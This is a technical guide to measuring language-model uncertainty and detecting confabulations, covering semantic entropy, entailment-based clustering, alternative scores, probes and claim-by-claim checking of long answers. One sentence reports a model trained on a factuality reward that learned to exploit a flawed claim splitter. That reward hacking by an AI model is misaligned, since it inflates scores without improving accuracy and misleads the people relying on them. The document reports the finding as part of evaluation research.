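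Imperfect clusters can still give useful scores. *Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health using semantic entropy* reports that clustering succeeded on only 30% of questions. Yet in expert validation, semantic entropy had a discrimination score of 0.97, while perplexity, a measure based on token probabilities, performed at chance level. This may be because splitting answers with the same meaning into separate clusters raises the scores of right and wrong answers alike, leaving much of their order unchanged. However, the higher scores would cause false alarms at a threshold chosen for cleaner clusters.

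### Merging answers that differ

Splitting equivalent answers into separate clusters causes false alarms, while merging answers that differ in meaning hides errors. If the judge puts G12D in the same cluster as G12C, the disagreement that would have exposed the confabulation disappears. This is especially serious when only one of ten samples gives a different answer, because a single mistaken match then makes the model look fully consistent.

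The riskiest pairs of answers share nearly all their words and differ in one name or digit. The temperature-scaling paper reports that entailment models often treat nearby dates, such as "20th December 1988" and "19/12/1988", as the same. It recommends first converting every date to the same year-month-day format. Ordinary code can then compare the dates exactly.

Cutting long answers to a token limit can remove the part where they differ. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) used DeBERTa as its judge and, in some runs, cut each pair of answers to 100 tokens in total. If two answers begin alike and name different drugs in their last sentences, a judge that sees only the shortened texts cannot tell them apart. A tester should check how many pairs exceed the limit.

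A prompt can also cause a model to group answers that differ in meaning. *Calibrated?* prompted the model to group answers that recommend the same drug or drug class. That may be reasonable for judging a general treatment plan, but it would group answers recommending two different drugs of the same class even if only one were safe for the patient.

### Why the order of answers can matter

Comparing each new answer with only one member of a cluster assumes that sameness is transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) lists this as an assumption of all cluster methods, along with the assumptions that sameness is a yes-or-no matter and that it holds in both directions.

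A model's judgements need not be transitive, so the order of the answers can change the score. Suppose a judge wrongly matches dates one day apart but separates dates two days apart, and each new answer is compared only with the first answer in each cluster. If the answers arrive as 20, 19 and 21 December, the other two both match the 20th, which gives one cluster and a score of zero. If the 19th comes first, the 20th joins it but the 21st starts a second cluster, and the score is positive.

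The looser rule has this problem even when the judge makes no mistakes. The answer "1998" matches both "1 October 1998" and "5 March 1998", but the two full dates contradict each other. If the year alone comes first, both dates join its cluster.

Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their clusters might depend on the order in which answers are compared, but say they noticed no problems from this in the outputs they inspected. The answers in their study were mostly short, and longer or vaguer ones may cause more problems. A tester can require each new answer to match every member of a cluster. This prevents chains of near-matches from merging into one cluster, but it takes more comparisons, and the order may still decide which cluster a borderline answer joins.

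### Auditing the judge on one's own data

Published accuracy figures come from particular models and question sets, so a tester should measure the judge on the answers it will compare. A few hours of labelling is usually enough.

1. Write down what counts as the same answer. The rules should cover the precision of dates and numbers, extra details, refusals, and specialist categories such as drug classes.
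2. Draw samples for real user questions at the temperature and answer length planned for the test, and run the clustering.
3. Pick 150 pairs at random that the algorithm put together and 150 that it separated, with no more than two pairs from any one question. A plain random sample might contain very few separated pairs.
4. Have two people label each pair by the written rules without seeing the algorithm's decision. If they often disagree with each other, the rules need work before anyone can measure the judge.
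5. Report two error rates. The merging rate is the share of joined pairs that the people would separate, and the splitting rate is the share of separated pairs that they would join. With 150 pairs, an observed rate of 5% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 2% to 10%.
6. Add some deliberately hard pairs. Change one name or digit in a correct answer, as Hoche and colleagues did, and check that the judge separates the two versions. Then write a number as a word and check that it joins them.
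7. Shuffle the answers to each question, cluster them again, and count how many questions end up with different clusters.

Many of the errors will probably involve numbers, dates and refusals. Simple code can often fix these errors without replacing the judge. The tester should then repeat the audit on fresh pairs, and repeat it again whenever the judge, the answering model or the prompt changes.

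## Turning agreement between answers into a score

After sorting the samples into clusters, a program has to reduce them to one number that a tester can compare with a threshold. Suppose that in ten answers to the question about sotorasib's target, a model names KRAS G12C six times, G12D three times and only "the KRAS protein" once (the counts are invented). These answers form clusters of six, three and one. Several formulas turn cluster sizes into a risk score, and they don't always rank questions in the same order.

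### The share of samples in the largest cluster

The simplest score is the majority share, the proportion of samples in the largest cluster. Here it is 0.6, and subtracting it from 1 gives a risk score of 0.4.

The majority share comes from a method for improving answers rather than testing them. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models write out their reasoning before each final answer. They sampled 40 solutions per question, ignored the reasoning and kept the most common final answer. One problem describes a 60-mile bike ride with a first stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end, and asks for the distance between the stops. The model's temperature-zero solution failed to subtract the last 15 miles and gave 40. Two sampled solutions reached the right answer, 25, by different methods. On GSM8K,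 a set of school maths problems, choosing the most common answer raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%.

The share of samples that agreed with the winning answer also correlated strongly with accuracy on GSM8K, so Wang and colleagues suggested treating low agreement as a sign of low confidence. They tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to the whole solution. When they adjusted the probabilities for length, accuracy was 74.1%, almost the same as with a plain count, because the adjusted probabilities were all close together. Without the adjustment, accuracy fell to 59.9%.

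Voting of this kind needs final answers that a program can match exactly, such as numbers. Clustering by meaning extends it to free text.

The majority share doesn't depend on how the remaining answers divide. If six of ten answers agree, the score is the same whether the other four agree with each other or all differ. The model has one strong rival answer if those four agree, but four different answers look more like guessing.

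Kang and colleagues point out that a score can describe either a question or one particular answer. The majority share describes the question, so it is still 0.6 when a user receives the G12D answer, which appears in only three of the ten samples. Studies partly avoid this problem by grading a separate low-temperature answer, which usually belongs to the largest cluster. A tester whose product shows users a random sample should also check which cluster that sample falls in.

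### From token probabilities to semantic entropy

Entropy measures how widely probability is spread over a set of outcomes. It is zero when one outcome has all the probability and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, is the entropy of the distribution over the meanings of a model's answers.

1. Find the probability of each sampled answer s, which is the product of its token probabilities.
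2. Add up the probabilities of all the answers in a cluster c. The sum, p(c), estimates how likely the model is to give that meaning in any wording.
3. Compute the entropy over the clusters: SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c).

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the second step with the capital of France. If a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy is 0.94. If the second answer is instead "It's Paris", the entropy over wordings is still 0.94, but the first two answers form one cluster with probability 0.9, so the semantic entropy is 0.33, which better reflects how little the answers disagree.

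Each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1, so a long answer gets a low probability even when every token was highly probable. The usual remedy is length normalisation, which replaces the product with the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If every token has probability 0.9, a two-token answer and a six-token answer both score 0.9, instead of 0.81 and 0.53. Normalised scores can add up to more than 1, as these do (1.8), so Farquhar and colleagues divide each cluster's total by the sum over all clusters. They say length normalisation has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification.

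Programs that report "semantic entropy" don't all use the same formula. The 2023 paper by Kuhn and colleagues estimates it as the unweighted average of −ln p(c) over the clusters, where p(c) is the probability of cluster c, so a cluster with one sample counts as much as one with six. Farquhar and colleagues weight each term by the cluster's probability. With cluster probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the first formula gives 1.34 and the second 0.90. A tester who takes a threshold from a paper has to check which formula the paper used.

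The discrete version drops the token probabilities and sets p(c) to the share of samples in the cluster, so it works with any service that returns text. It seems to perform about as well. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) tested both versions on six open models, and their average AUROCs matched to two decimal places on every model. Judging by the voting results, this may be because length-normalised probabilities are all similar, which would make weighting by them nearly the same as counting.

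### A worked example

For clusters of six, three and one, discrete semantic entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats.

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Some programs use base 2 instead and report the same result as 1.30 bits. Raising e to the entropy in nats gives a number that is easier to interpret. Here it is about 2.5, so the answers are as spread out as they would be across two and a half equally likely meanings.

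| Cluster sizes | Share outside the largest cluster | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| 7, 3 | 0.3 | 0.61 |
| 6, 4 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.4 | 0.90 |
| 5, 3, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 1.17 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.4 | 1.23 |
| ten clusters of 1 | 0.9 | 2.30 |

A single clustering mistake can change the score a lot. If the equivalence check wrongly groups "the KRAS protein" with G12C, the clusters become seven and three and the entropy drops from 0.90 to 0.61. Grouping that vague answer with G12D instead gives 0.67. The worst mistake is to merge G12C with G12D, which leaves clusters of nine and one and an entropy of 0.33, even though the model gave the wrong mutant three times in ten. Wrongly splitting one answer off from the six G12C answers raises the entropy to 1.17. Any of the three merges would bring the score below a threshold of 0.8, and the question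 would be accepted.

The discrete score is also coarse. Ten samples can form only 42 different sets of cluster sizes, so many questions tie. Ties are most common at zero, the score when all samples agree, and a tester who wants to flag a few more questions has no way to choose among those tied there.

### The Nature study

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on two question sets, using versions of Meta's OPT model. Farquhar and colleagues made the method widely known with a larger study, published in *Nature* in 2024. It used five question sets: TriviaQA for trivia, SQuAD for general knowledge, BioASQ for the life sciences, NQ-Open for real Google searches and SVAMP for elementary maths problems. The researchers took 400 test questions from each set and withheld the passages that come with some of the questions, because the models made too few errors to study when they had the passages.

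The experiments used six models: Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon Instruct with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral Instruct with 7 billion. Each model answered every question in one sentence, once at a temperature of 0.1 and ten times at 1.0. GPT-4 graded the low-temperature answer against the reference answer, and GPT-3.5 judged entailment among the ten answers sampled at 1.0.

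| Method | Average AUROC, 30 combinations of model and question set | Graded examples it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 | none |
| P(True) | 0.698 | up to 20 in the prompt |
| Naive entropy | 0.691 | none |
| Embedding regression | 0.687 | a training set |

Naive entropy uses the same samples and length-normalised probabilities as semantic entropy but does not cluster the answers by meaning, so comparing the two methods shows what clustering adds. When Llama 2 Chat 70B was asked which sector of construction builds refineries, it gave the same answer in several wordings, and only naive entropy flagged it. Both methods flagged the model's answers about what the protein STARD10 does, which described a different function each time.

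P(True) is the probability a model assigns to an answer being true. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) introduced it with a prompt that contained a question, five of the model's own sampled answers labelled as brainstormed ideas, and one of these as a possible answer. The model then chose between "(A) True" and "(B) False", and the probability of "(A)" was the score. Without graded examples in the prompt, the probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. Including the other samples helped more on short answers than on longer tasks such as writing code. Farquhar and colleagues showed the model all ten samples and up to 20 graded examples. Where a service hid token probabilities, they asked the model ten times whether the answer was true and calculated the share of "yes" replies. Kang and colleagues classify P(True) as a method that needs only one answer,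 so results under that name may come from different procedures.

Embedding regression trains a logistic regression classifier on the model's final hidden state, the list of numbers that the last layer computes, to predict whether the model will answer correctly. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* used a more compute-intensive form of this method, retraining the entire model to predict its own success. That version was well calibrated on trivia questions like those in its training data, but often poorly calibrated on other tasks. Embedding regression had the same weakness, and its performance dropped further when the training questions came from a different set.

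Semantic entropy's average AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across the model families and sizes. It also had the highest area under the rejection accuracy curve, which averages the accuracy of the remaining answers as the system refuses more questions. Farquhar and colleagues regard the AUROC as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations, because the wrong answers also included repeated errors, which the method isn't designed to catch.

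They drew two broader conclusions. The first is that sampling a model's answers repeatedly reveals more about what it doesn't know than asking it directly. The second is that confabulations are a principal kind of error, since a method that detects only unstable answers did better than a classifier that could in theory learn to spot any kind of error. The evidence for the second conclusion is weaker, because the classifier may have done badly only because it was simple and had a few hundred training questions per set.

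Semantic entropy's lead over P(True) also depends on the setup. *Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) used the same five question sets, with DeBERTa as the judge of entailment and Llama 3 8B as the grader. For Llama 2 70B Chat, P(True) beat semantic entropy on four of the five, with an average of 0.77 against 0.70. Nguyen and colleagues found the opposite on all six of their models. Farquhar and colleagues noted that P(True) seemed to improve with model size and might become more competitive. Semantic entropy's advantage over naive entropy is better supported and has a clear explanation.

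### Scores that use degrees of similarity

Semantic entropy counts two answers as either the same or different. Nikitin and colleagues point out that it therefore separates "apple" from "Granny Smith" as completely as it separates "apple" from "house". Their alternative, kernel language entropy, uses a table of similarities between all pairs of answers. It is easiest to follow with two answers whose similarity is s, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The scaled table is

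| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 1/2 | s/2 |
| Answer 2 | s/2 | 1/2 |

The eigenvalues of this table are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2, which always add up to 1. Using them in place of the cluster probabilities in the entropy formula gives the von Neumann entropy, a measure from quantum physics. The result is 0.69 for s = 0, the same as for two separate clusters, and 0 for s = 1, the same as for one cluster. For s = 0.5 it is 0.56, a value that discrete semantic entropy can't produce from two samples. If the answers fall into groups with similarity 1 within each group and 0 between groups, the score equals discrete semantic entropy for any number of samples.

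To fill in the table, an entailment model labels every pair of answers in both directions. Each entailment label adds 1 to the strength of the link between the two answers, each neutral label adds 0.5, and each contradiction label adds nothing. The program then calculates how much heat would flow between answers along these links in a fixed time. Two answers can therefore count as similar because both resemble a third. The method needs no token probabilities, and the arithmetic takes negligible time compared with running the models.

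Across 60 combinations of model and question set, kernel language entropy did better overall than semantic entropy. For Llama 2 70B Chat, it averaged 0.79 against 0.70. Other groups have not found the same advantage. Kernel language entropy scored higher than semantic entropy in only one of six comparisons by Kang and colleagues (0.820 against 0.813). Nguyen and colleagues found that the version without token probabilities was no better than discrete semantic entropy on any of their six models.

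Nguyen and colleagues were concerned with longer answers. The more words an answer has, the more ways it can differ from the others. For Llama-3.1-8B on SQuAD questions, the rank correlation between answer length and the number of clusters was 0.83. Once every sample is alone in its cluster, discrete semantic entropy is 2.30 for any set of ten, whether the answers are close variants or have nothing in common. Their replacement, semantic nearest neighbour entropy, needs no clusters:

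SNNE = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln Σⱼ exp(f(i, j)/τ)

f(i, j) is the similarity of answers i and j. For each answer, the program adds up the exponentials of its similarities to all n answers, including itself, and takes the logarithm. It then averages these logarithms and reverses the sign, so close agreement gives a low score. The setting τ controls how much the most similar answers dominate the sum, and results barely changed for values between 0.1 and 100. At τ = 1, ten identical answers score −3.30 and ten with nothing in common score −2.46, so a threshold chosen for semantic entropy is meaningless on this scale.

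On short answers the gain was modest, between 0.01 and 0.04 in average AUROC over discrete semantic entropy. It was larger on one-sentence summaries, where the measure was the prediction–rejection ratio, which is 0 when a system rejects answers at random and 1 when it rejects them in the ideal order. The ratio rose from 0.14 to 0.26 with one way of grading summaries and from 0.37 to 0.64 with another. But the similarity f in these tests and the first way of grading both used ROUGE-L, which measures shared word sequences, and this overlap may have given the score an advantage under that grading.

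Word overlap is also risky for facts. "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C" and "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12D" share three of their four words, so their overlap score would be high even though they disagree about the drug's target. Any graded score needs a similarity measure that falls sharply when the decisive detail changes. Entailment labels can provide this when the entailment model correctly classifies the answers as contradictory.

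Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, object that clusters depend on the order of the answers and that von Neumann entropy fixes how much rare meanings count. They let each answer belong partly to several groups, and replace the usual entropy with Rényi entropy, which has an adjustable order α:

H(α) = ln(Σ pᵅ) / (1 − α)

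The simpler scores are special or limiting cases of the formula. For clusters of six, three and one answers, H approaches the ordinary semantic entropy, 0.90, as α approaches 1. At α = 0 it is ln 3, or 1.10, which depends only on the number of clusters. At α = 2 it is 0.78, and as α grows without limit it approaches −ln 0.6, or 0.51, which depends only on the majority share. Raising α makes the score less sensitive to rare answers, until it depends mainly on the most common one.

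Counting clusters, the lowest-order score, discards useful information. Kuhn and colleagues found that the count had an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA, against 0.83 for semantic entropy, and 0.66 against 0.77 on CoQA. A high order should help when the judge often puts single answers in their own clusters by mistake, but it will also hide rare answers that really differ.

Another drawback of graded scores such as kernel language entropy and SNNE is that a tester can't simply apply the corrections for unseen meanings to them. Neither score directly estimates the entropy of the model's true distribution over meanings, which is why McCabe and colleagues exclude both from their list of explicit estimators of semantic entropy.

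### Combining disagreement with the model's own probabilities

CoCoA, which Vashurin and colleagues proposed in 2025, combines disagreement among samples with the probability of the answer under test. Kang and colleagues give the formula as

U = (1 − p) × average of (1 − sᵢ)

where p is the probability the model assigned to the answer and sᵢ is the answer's similarity to sample i. If the model gave the G12C answer a probability of 0.5 and six of ten samples fully match it while four don't match at all, the score is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. For the G12D answer, with a probability of 0.2 and three matches, it is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Unlike semantic entropy, CoCoA can therefore give two answers to the same question different risks.

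CoCoA aims to combine two signals that fail in different ways. An answer can have a low probability merely because it can be worded in many ways, and high agreement then keeps the risk score low. But if a rival answer happens not to appear among a few samples, the agreement factor is zero, and so is the product, however low the answer's probability. CoCoA therefore gives a repeated error the minimum risk score, as semantic entropy does.

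The factor 1 − p affects the score less as answers get longer. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give p = 0.12, and fifty give 0.005. For a long answer, 1 − p is therefore close to 1, and the score is almost the same as plain disagreement. Any benefit from the probabilities should appear mainly on short answers. Kang and colleagues did not test CoCoA.

*Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) applies von Neumann entropy to the model's candidate tokens, using both their probabilities and how they are related in meaning. Ordinary token entropy rises whenever several continuations are likely, even if they are synonyms.

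### Predicting the score without extra samples

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Semantic Entropy Probes* that calculating semantic entropy takes five to ten times as much computation as answering once. Their probe predicts from a single run whether the semantic entropy would be high, using the model's hidden states, which are the numbers each layer computes for each token.

To train a probe, the researchers run the model once on each training question at temperature 0 and save the hidden state at one layer and one token. They then draw ten samples per question at temperature 1 and compute the discrete semantic entropy. They divide the entropies into high and low groups, choosing the cut-off that minimizes the total squared distance between each entropy and its group's average. They then fit a logistic regression that predicts the group from the hidden state. After training,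 the probe adds almost no computation.

The probe learns to predict disagreement between answers rather than error, so its training questions need no reference answers. A hospital could train one on thousands of its own users' questions without paying anyone to grade the replies. The probe can also read the hidden state at the last token of the question, so a system could send a question with high predicted disagreement to a search tool or a person without first generating an answer.

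Kossen and colleagues compared these probes with similar ones trained directly on whether answers were correct, using four question sets and five models. The semantic entropy probes transferred better to new kinds of question. They argue that uncertainty over meanings is a property of the model, so the hidden states should encode it, whereas correctness also depends on facts outside the model. Neither kind of probe performed as well as the methods that draw ten samples.

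The choice of training target limits what a probe can detect. A probe that perfectly predicted semantic entropy would still miss errors the model repeats across answers, and it would learn any systematic mistakes in the clustering. A probe trained on correctness could in principle learn to recognise some repeated errors, but it needs graded answers and is less certain to work on new subjects. Both probes need access to the model's hidden states, which most commercial services don't provide.

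### Which score to compute

| Score | Describes | Extra samples when in use | What it needs from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority share, discrete semantic entropy | the question | yes | text only |
| Semantic entropy with probabilities | the question | yes | token probabilities |
| P(True), as in the Nature study | one answer | yes | token probabilities, or repeated yes-or-no replies |
| Kernel language entropy, SNNE | the question | yes | text only |
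| CoCoA | one answer | yes | token probabilities |
| Semantic entropy probe | the question | no | hidden states |

Discrete semantic entropy is a sensible starting point for short answers, since it works with any model and the version that uses probabilities has shown no consistent advantage. If most questions produce nearly as many clusters as samples, a graded score is worth trying, provided the tester has checked its similarity measure on answers with changed names and numbers.

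A tester who saves the sampled answers, the entailment labels for every pair in both directions, and any token probabilities can later calculate nearly all of these scores with little extra computation. The tester can then see which score best separates right from wrong answers on a few hundred graded questions. The clustering algorithm normally skips many of the comparisons, so the tester has to run those as well.

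## Testing a long answer claim by claim

All the scores in the previous section treat an answer as either entirely right or entirely wrong. That works for a short answer such as "KRAS G12C", but a one-paragraph biography may contain twenty true statements and one false one.

### Why whole paragraphs are hard to compare

Suppose a tester asks a model twice for a short biography of Karin Ahlmark, a Swedish chemist invented for this example. One answer gives her birthplace and university, and the other gives her field of research and a prize. Both may be true, but neither entails the other, so a clustering program puts them in different clusters. Ten such answers would form ten clusters and reach the maximum entropy, no matter how accurate they were.

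Resampling one sentence at a time has the same problem. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the new sentence may describe the person's family on one run and their profession on the next. This variation reflects uncertainty about which fact to mention, and is weak evidence about whether the model would state either fact correctly.

Another method lists the claims in each sampled answer and measures how much the lists overlap. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) divides the number of claims that two answers share by the number of distinct claims in the two combined. Two answers with ten true claims each, five of them shared, would score only 5/15, or 0.33. On 600 answers from four small models, this measure had an AUROC of 0.638.

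In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) measured how much splitting a long answer into claims improves confidence scores. They had five models write biographies and correlated several confidence scores with the share of each biography that was correct. Semantic entropy over whole biographies gave correlations of 0.31 to 0.47, while scoring each claim separately and averaging the results gave 0.56 to 0.73.

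### Splitting the answer

*FActScore* (2023) popularised the usual approach, in which a language model breaks an answer into short statements and a grader checks each one. It used biographies because they contain specific facts and Wikipedia covers people reasonably well. Many later tests also use biographies, so their results may not carry over to other kinds of writing.

A claim can be checked on its own if a reader who sees nothing else can tell what would make it true. It should contain one fact and name its subject instead of saying "she", and evidence must be able to settle it. "Ahlmark was an inspiring teacher" is an opinion, so disagreement about it between samples is not a factual error. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, object that earlier methods treat every statement as verifiable, which makes those methods unsuitable for most kinds of text.

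Splitting errors can change the verdict in several ways. The first three examples here are invented.

| Error | Original text | Extracted claim | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost context | She returned there in 1950. | She returned there in 1950. | Nobody can tell who returned or where |
| Dropped qualifier | She may have met Marie Curie. | She met Marie Curie. | A cautious statement becomes a false one |
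| Bundled facts | She was born in Uppsala in 1911. | Ahlmark was born in Uppsala in 1911. | A wrong year also condemns the right town |
| No claim at all | A list of a singer's releases | "One Moment More" | A bare title passes as a supported fact |

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that VERISCORE's splitter extracted bare song titles and labelled them supported. Repeated and irrelevant claims also passed, which raised the score without making the answer more accurate. One model trained to maximise a factuality reward learned to exploit this.

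Entailment models can catch some of these errors. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) recommends discarding any claim that the original text does not support. This would remove the claim that dropped the qualifier, because "may have met" doesn't entail "met". *DecMetrics* (2025) checks for omissions by joining the claims and measuring how strongly they entail the original. Lost context needs a different remedy, such as the one in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), which rewrote each sentence in summaries of films and books to make sense alone before splitting it.

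### How much the results depend on the splitter

Two splitters rarely produce the same list of claims. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* compared claims extracted by Mistral-7B and InstructGPT from the same biographies. Only 40% to 49% had a word-for-word match in the other list. But word overlap with the closest claim in the other list was 0.80 to 0.85, so many of the differences were probably only in wording.

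*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* found that the same text can get a different FActScore when the method of splitting it into claims changes, and that a higher score does not necessarily mean better claims. The worked examples in the splitting prompt seemed to matter more than the instructions, though the number of examples made little difference.

The size of the unit matters even more. In the biographies that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for Bouchard and colleagues, 28% of claims were incorrect, but 54% of sentences were, because one false detail can make a whole sentence incorrect. Errors were also harder to detect by sentence, with a best AUROC of 0.68, against 0.80 for claims.

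These figures also depend on how accurately the claims were graded. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), a model marked 20 of 100 biographical claims as contradicted by Wikipedia, but manual inspection overturned 15 of those judgments. A tester who relies on automatic grading should at least read the claims marked wrong.

### Asking the model about each claim

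Farquhar and colleagues turn each claim back into short questions, so that the ordinary consistency test can be used:

1. A language model lists the factual claims in the paragraph.
2. For each claim, a model writes three questions that the claim might answer. The prompt rules out yes-or-no questions and asks the model to keep the claim's own facts out of the question. Running it twice gives six questions.
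3. The original model answers each question three times, in as few words as possible, with the preceding text in view.
4. A program computes the discrete semantic entropy of the three answers together with the original claim. Including the claim helps to expose cases where the new answers agree with one another but not with it.
5. The average entropy over the six questions is the claim's risk score.

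They tested this on the GPT-4 biographies mentioned earlier, in which 45 of 150 claims were false. The 21 subjects had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online, and the researchers labelled every claim by hand. They compared semantic entropy with a version of P(True) and with simply asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. Semantic entropy had a substantially higher AUROC than both alternatives, though the article plots the AUROCs without printing their values. It also gave the highest accuracy as long as the system kept at least 80% of the claims. When the system kept fewer, P(True) was slightly more accurate.

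The sample of 45 false and 105 true claims is small, so an AUROC near 0.8 has a margin of error of about 0.08 either way, even if the claims are independent. Farquhar and colleagues say that badly aimed questions were the main source of error.

Later results conflict. *SeSE* (2025) tested the method on 7,407 claims by DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash and found AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.85. Bouchard and colleagues got only 0.56 to 0.65 from their versions of it.

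The size of the claims may explain part of this gap. Bouchard and colleagues split each answer into about 25 small claims, many of which led to poor questions. For example, one claim was that Katherine Ryan was an actor. "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several right answers, because she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, and "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" gives the answer away. A larger claim that lists all her professions allows a question with one complete answer. Farquhar and colleagues used larger claims like this, and asked six questions per claim instead of one.

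### Comparing each sentence with other samples

In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) checked answers without using questions. They generated a main answer at temperature zero and 20 further samples at temperature 1, then compared each sentence of the main answer with every sample.

There are five ways to make the comparison:

- **BERTScore** finds the most similar sentence in each sample, using embeddings of the words. The risk is 1 minus the average similarity.
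- **Question answering** generates multiple-choice questions from the sentence. A separate model answers them once from the main answer and once from each sample, and the risk rises with the share of answers that differ.
- **Word counts** (the unigram variant) measure how often each word appears across the samples and the main answer. The rarest word in the sentence sets the risk.
- **Entailment** takes each sample as text A and the sentence as text B. It divides the probability of contradiction by the combined probability of contradiction and entailment, ignoring "neutral", and averages the result over the samples.
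- **Prompting** asks a language model whether the sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the risk is again the average.

The test used 238 passages about people and other subjects, written by GPT-3. Annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences and found errors in 73% of them. The main measure was the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision across all detection rates. Scoring sentences at random gives an area equal to the share of sentences in the class being sought, so chance is 73 out of 100 for finding wrong sentences and 27 for finding right ones.

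| Comparison | Finding wrong sentences (chance 73) | Finding right sentences (chance 27) | Correlation with human passage scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's average token probability | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.57 |
| BERTScore | 82.0 | 44.2 | 0.58 |
| Question answering | 84.3 | 48.1 | 0.61 |
| Word counts | 85.6 | 58.5 | 0.65 |
| Entailment | 92.5 | 66.1 | 0.74 |
| Prompting | 93.4 | 67.1 | 0.78 |

The entailment version came close to prompting with much less computation. But part of the test was easy, because 32 of the passages were completely made up. When Manakul and colleagues removed those and looked only for serious errors, prompting scored 53 against a chance level of 30. Users usually need to find one bad sentence in a mostly sound passage, which is much harder.

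Later methods keep the same idea but change the unit they check or what they compare it with. Bouchard and colleagues compared each claim with ten whole sampled answers and used the entailment probability alone as the confidence score. Across all ten combinations of five models and two question sets, this score had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.79 and was the best or within 0.01 of the best. A more complex method pools the claims from every sample and gives the highest scores to those best connected in a network of claims and samples, but it brought almost no improvement.

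In *SelfCheck-Eval*, Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues (2026) repeated the original test with GPT-4o as the judge. The score for finding wrong sentences barely changed (94.0), while the score for finding right sentences rose to 74.1.

The results were far worse on 998 competition maths problems that GPT-4o had tried to solve. The entailment version of SelfCheckGPT scored 87.6 for finding flawed solutions and 17.5 for finding correct ones. Because 86% of the solutions were flawed, chance levels were 86 and 14, so it barely beat chance on either task. Muhammed and colleagues conclude that such methods detect errors well but struggle to confirm correct reasoning, which seems too generous. Prompting GPT-3.5 scored higher, at 95.7 and 57.0.

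### A worked example

The model's main answer is "Karin Ahlmark was a Swedish chemist. She was born in Uppsala in 1911. She taught at Lund and won a state prize." Only the year is wrong. The tester splits the answer into six claims and compares each with five more answers sampled from the model. Each claim's risk is the share of those samples that do not entail it.

For comparison, the last column shows a shortened form of the question method, with one question per claim. Each value is the semantic entropy of three new answers and the original claim taken together. All the results are invented.

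| Claim | Samples that support it | Samples that contradict it | Samples that omit it | Risk from samples | Entropy from questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahlmark was Swedish | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ahlmark was a chemist | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Ahlmark was born in Uppsala | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Ahlmark was born in 1911 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.04 |
| Ahlmark taught at Lund | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
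| Ahlmark won a state prize | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0.6 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.7 for either score, the test flags only the year of birth, and therefore the second sentence. Each method comes closest to a false alarm on a different claim. The samples give the prize a fairly high risk score because three of them don't mention it. The question about her profession produces "teacher" once and "chemist" twice, although both are true.

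Counting only contradictions, which seems fairer, would reduce the prize's risk to zero. However, Bouchard and colleagues found that entailment worked better in all ten of their comparisons. A likely reason is that most samples leave out an invented detail instead of contradicting it. Using entailment also makes true but obscure facts look suspicious.

### Counting the model calls

The table gives the number of model calls needed to test an answer with five sentences and 25 claims, about the average in Bouchard and colleagues' data. It excludes the call that produced the answer.

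| Method | Language model calls | Pairs for a small entailment model |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences against 10 samples | 10 | 50 |
| Claims against 5 samples | 6 | 125 |
| Claims against 10 samples | 11 | 250 |
| Network of claims from 10 samples | about 31 | about 750 |
| SelfCheckGPT with prompting, 20 samples | 120 | none |
| One question per claim, six answers each | 176 | 125 |
| Six questions per claim, three answers each | 501 | up to 900 |

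Each sample is a full answer, while the replies to questions are only a few words long. Comparing claims with samples is still the better default, and Bouchard and colleagues found negligible gains beyond five samples. The question method is worth trying on a few important claims, especially ones that most samples would leave out.

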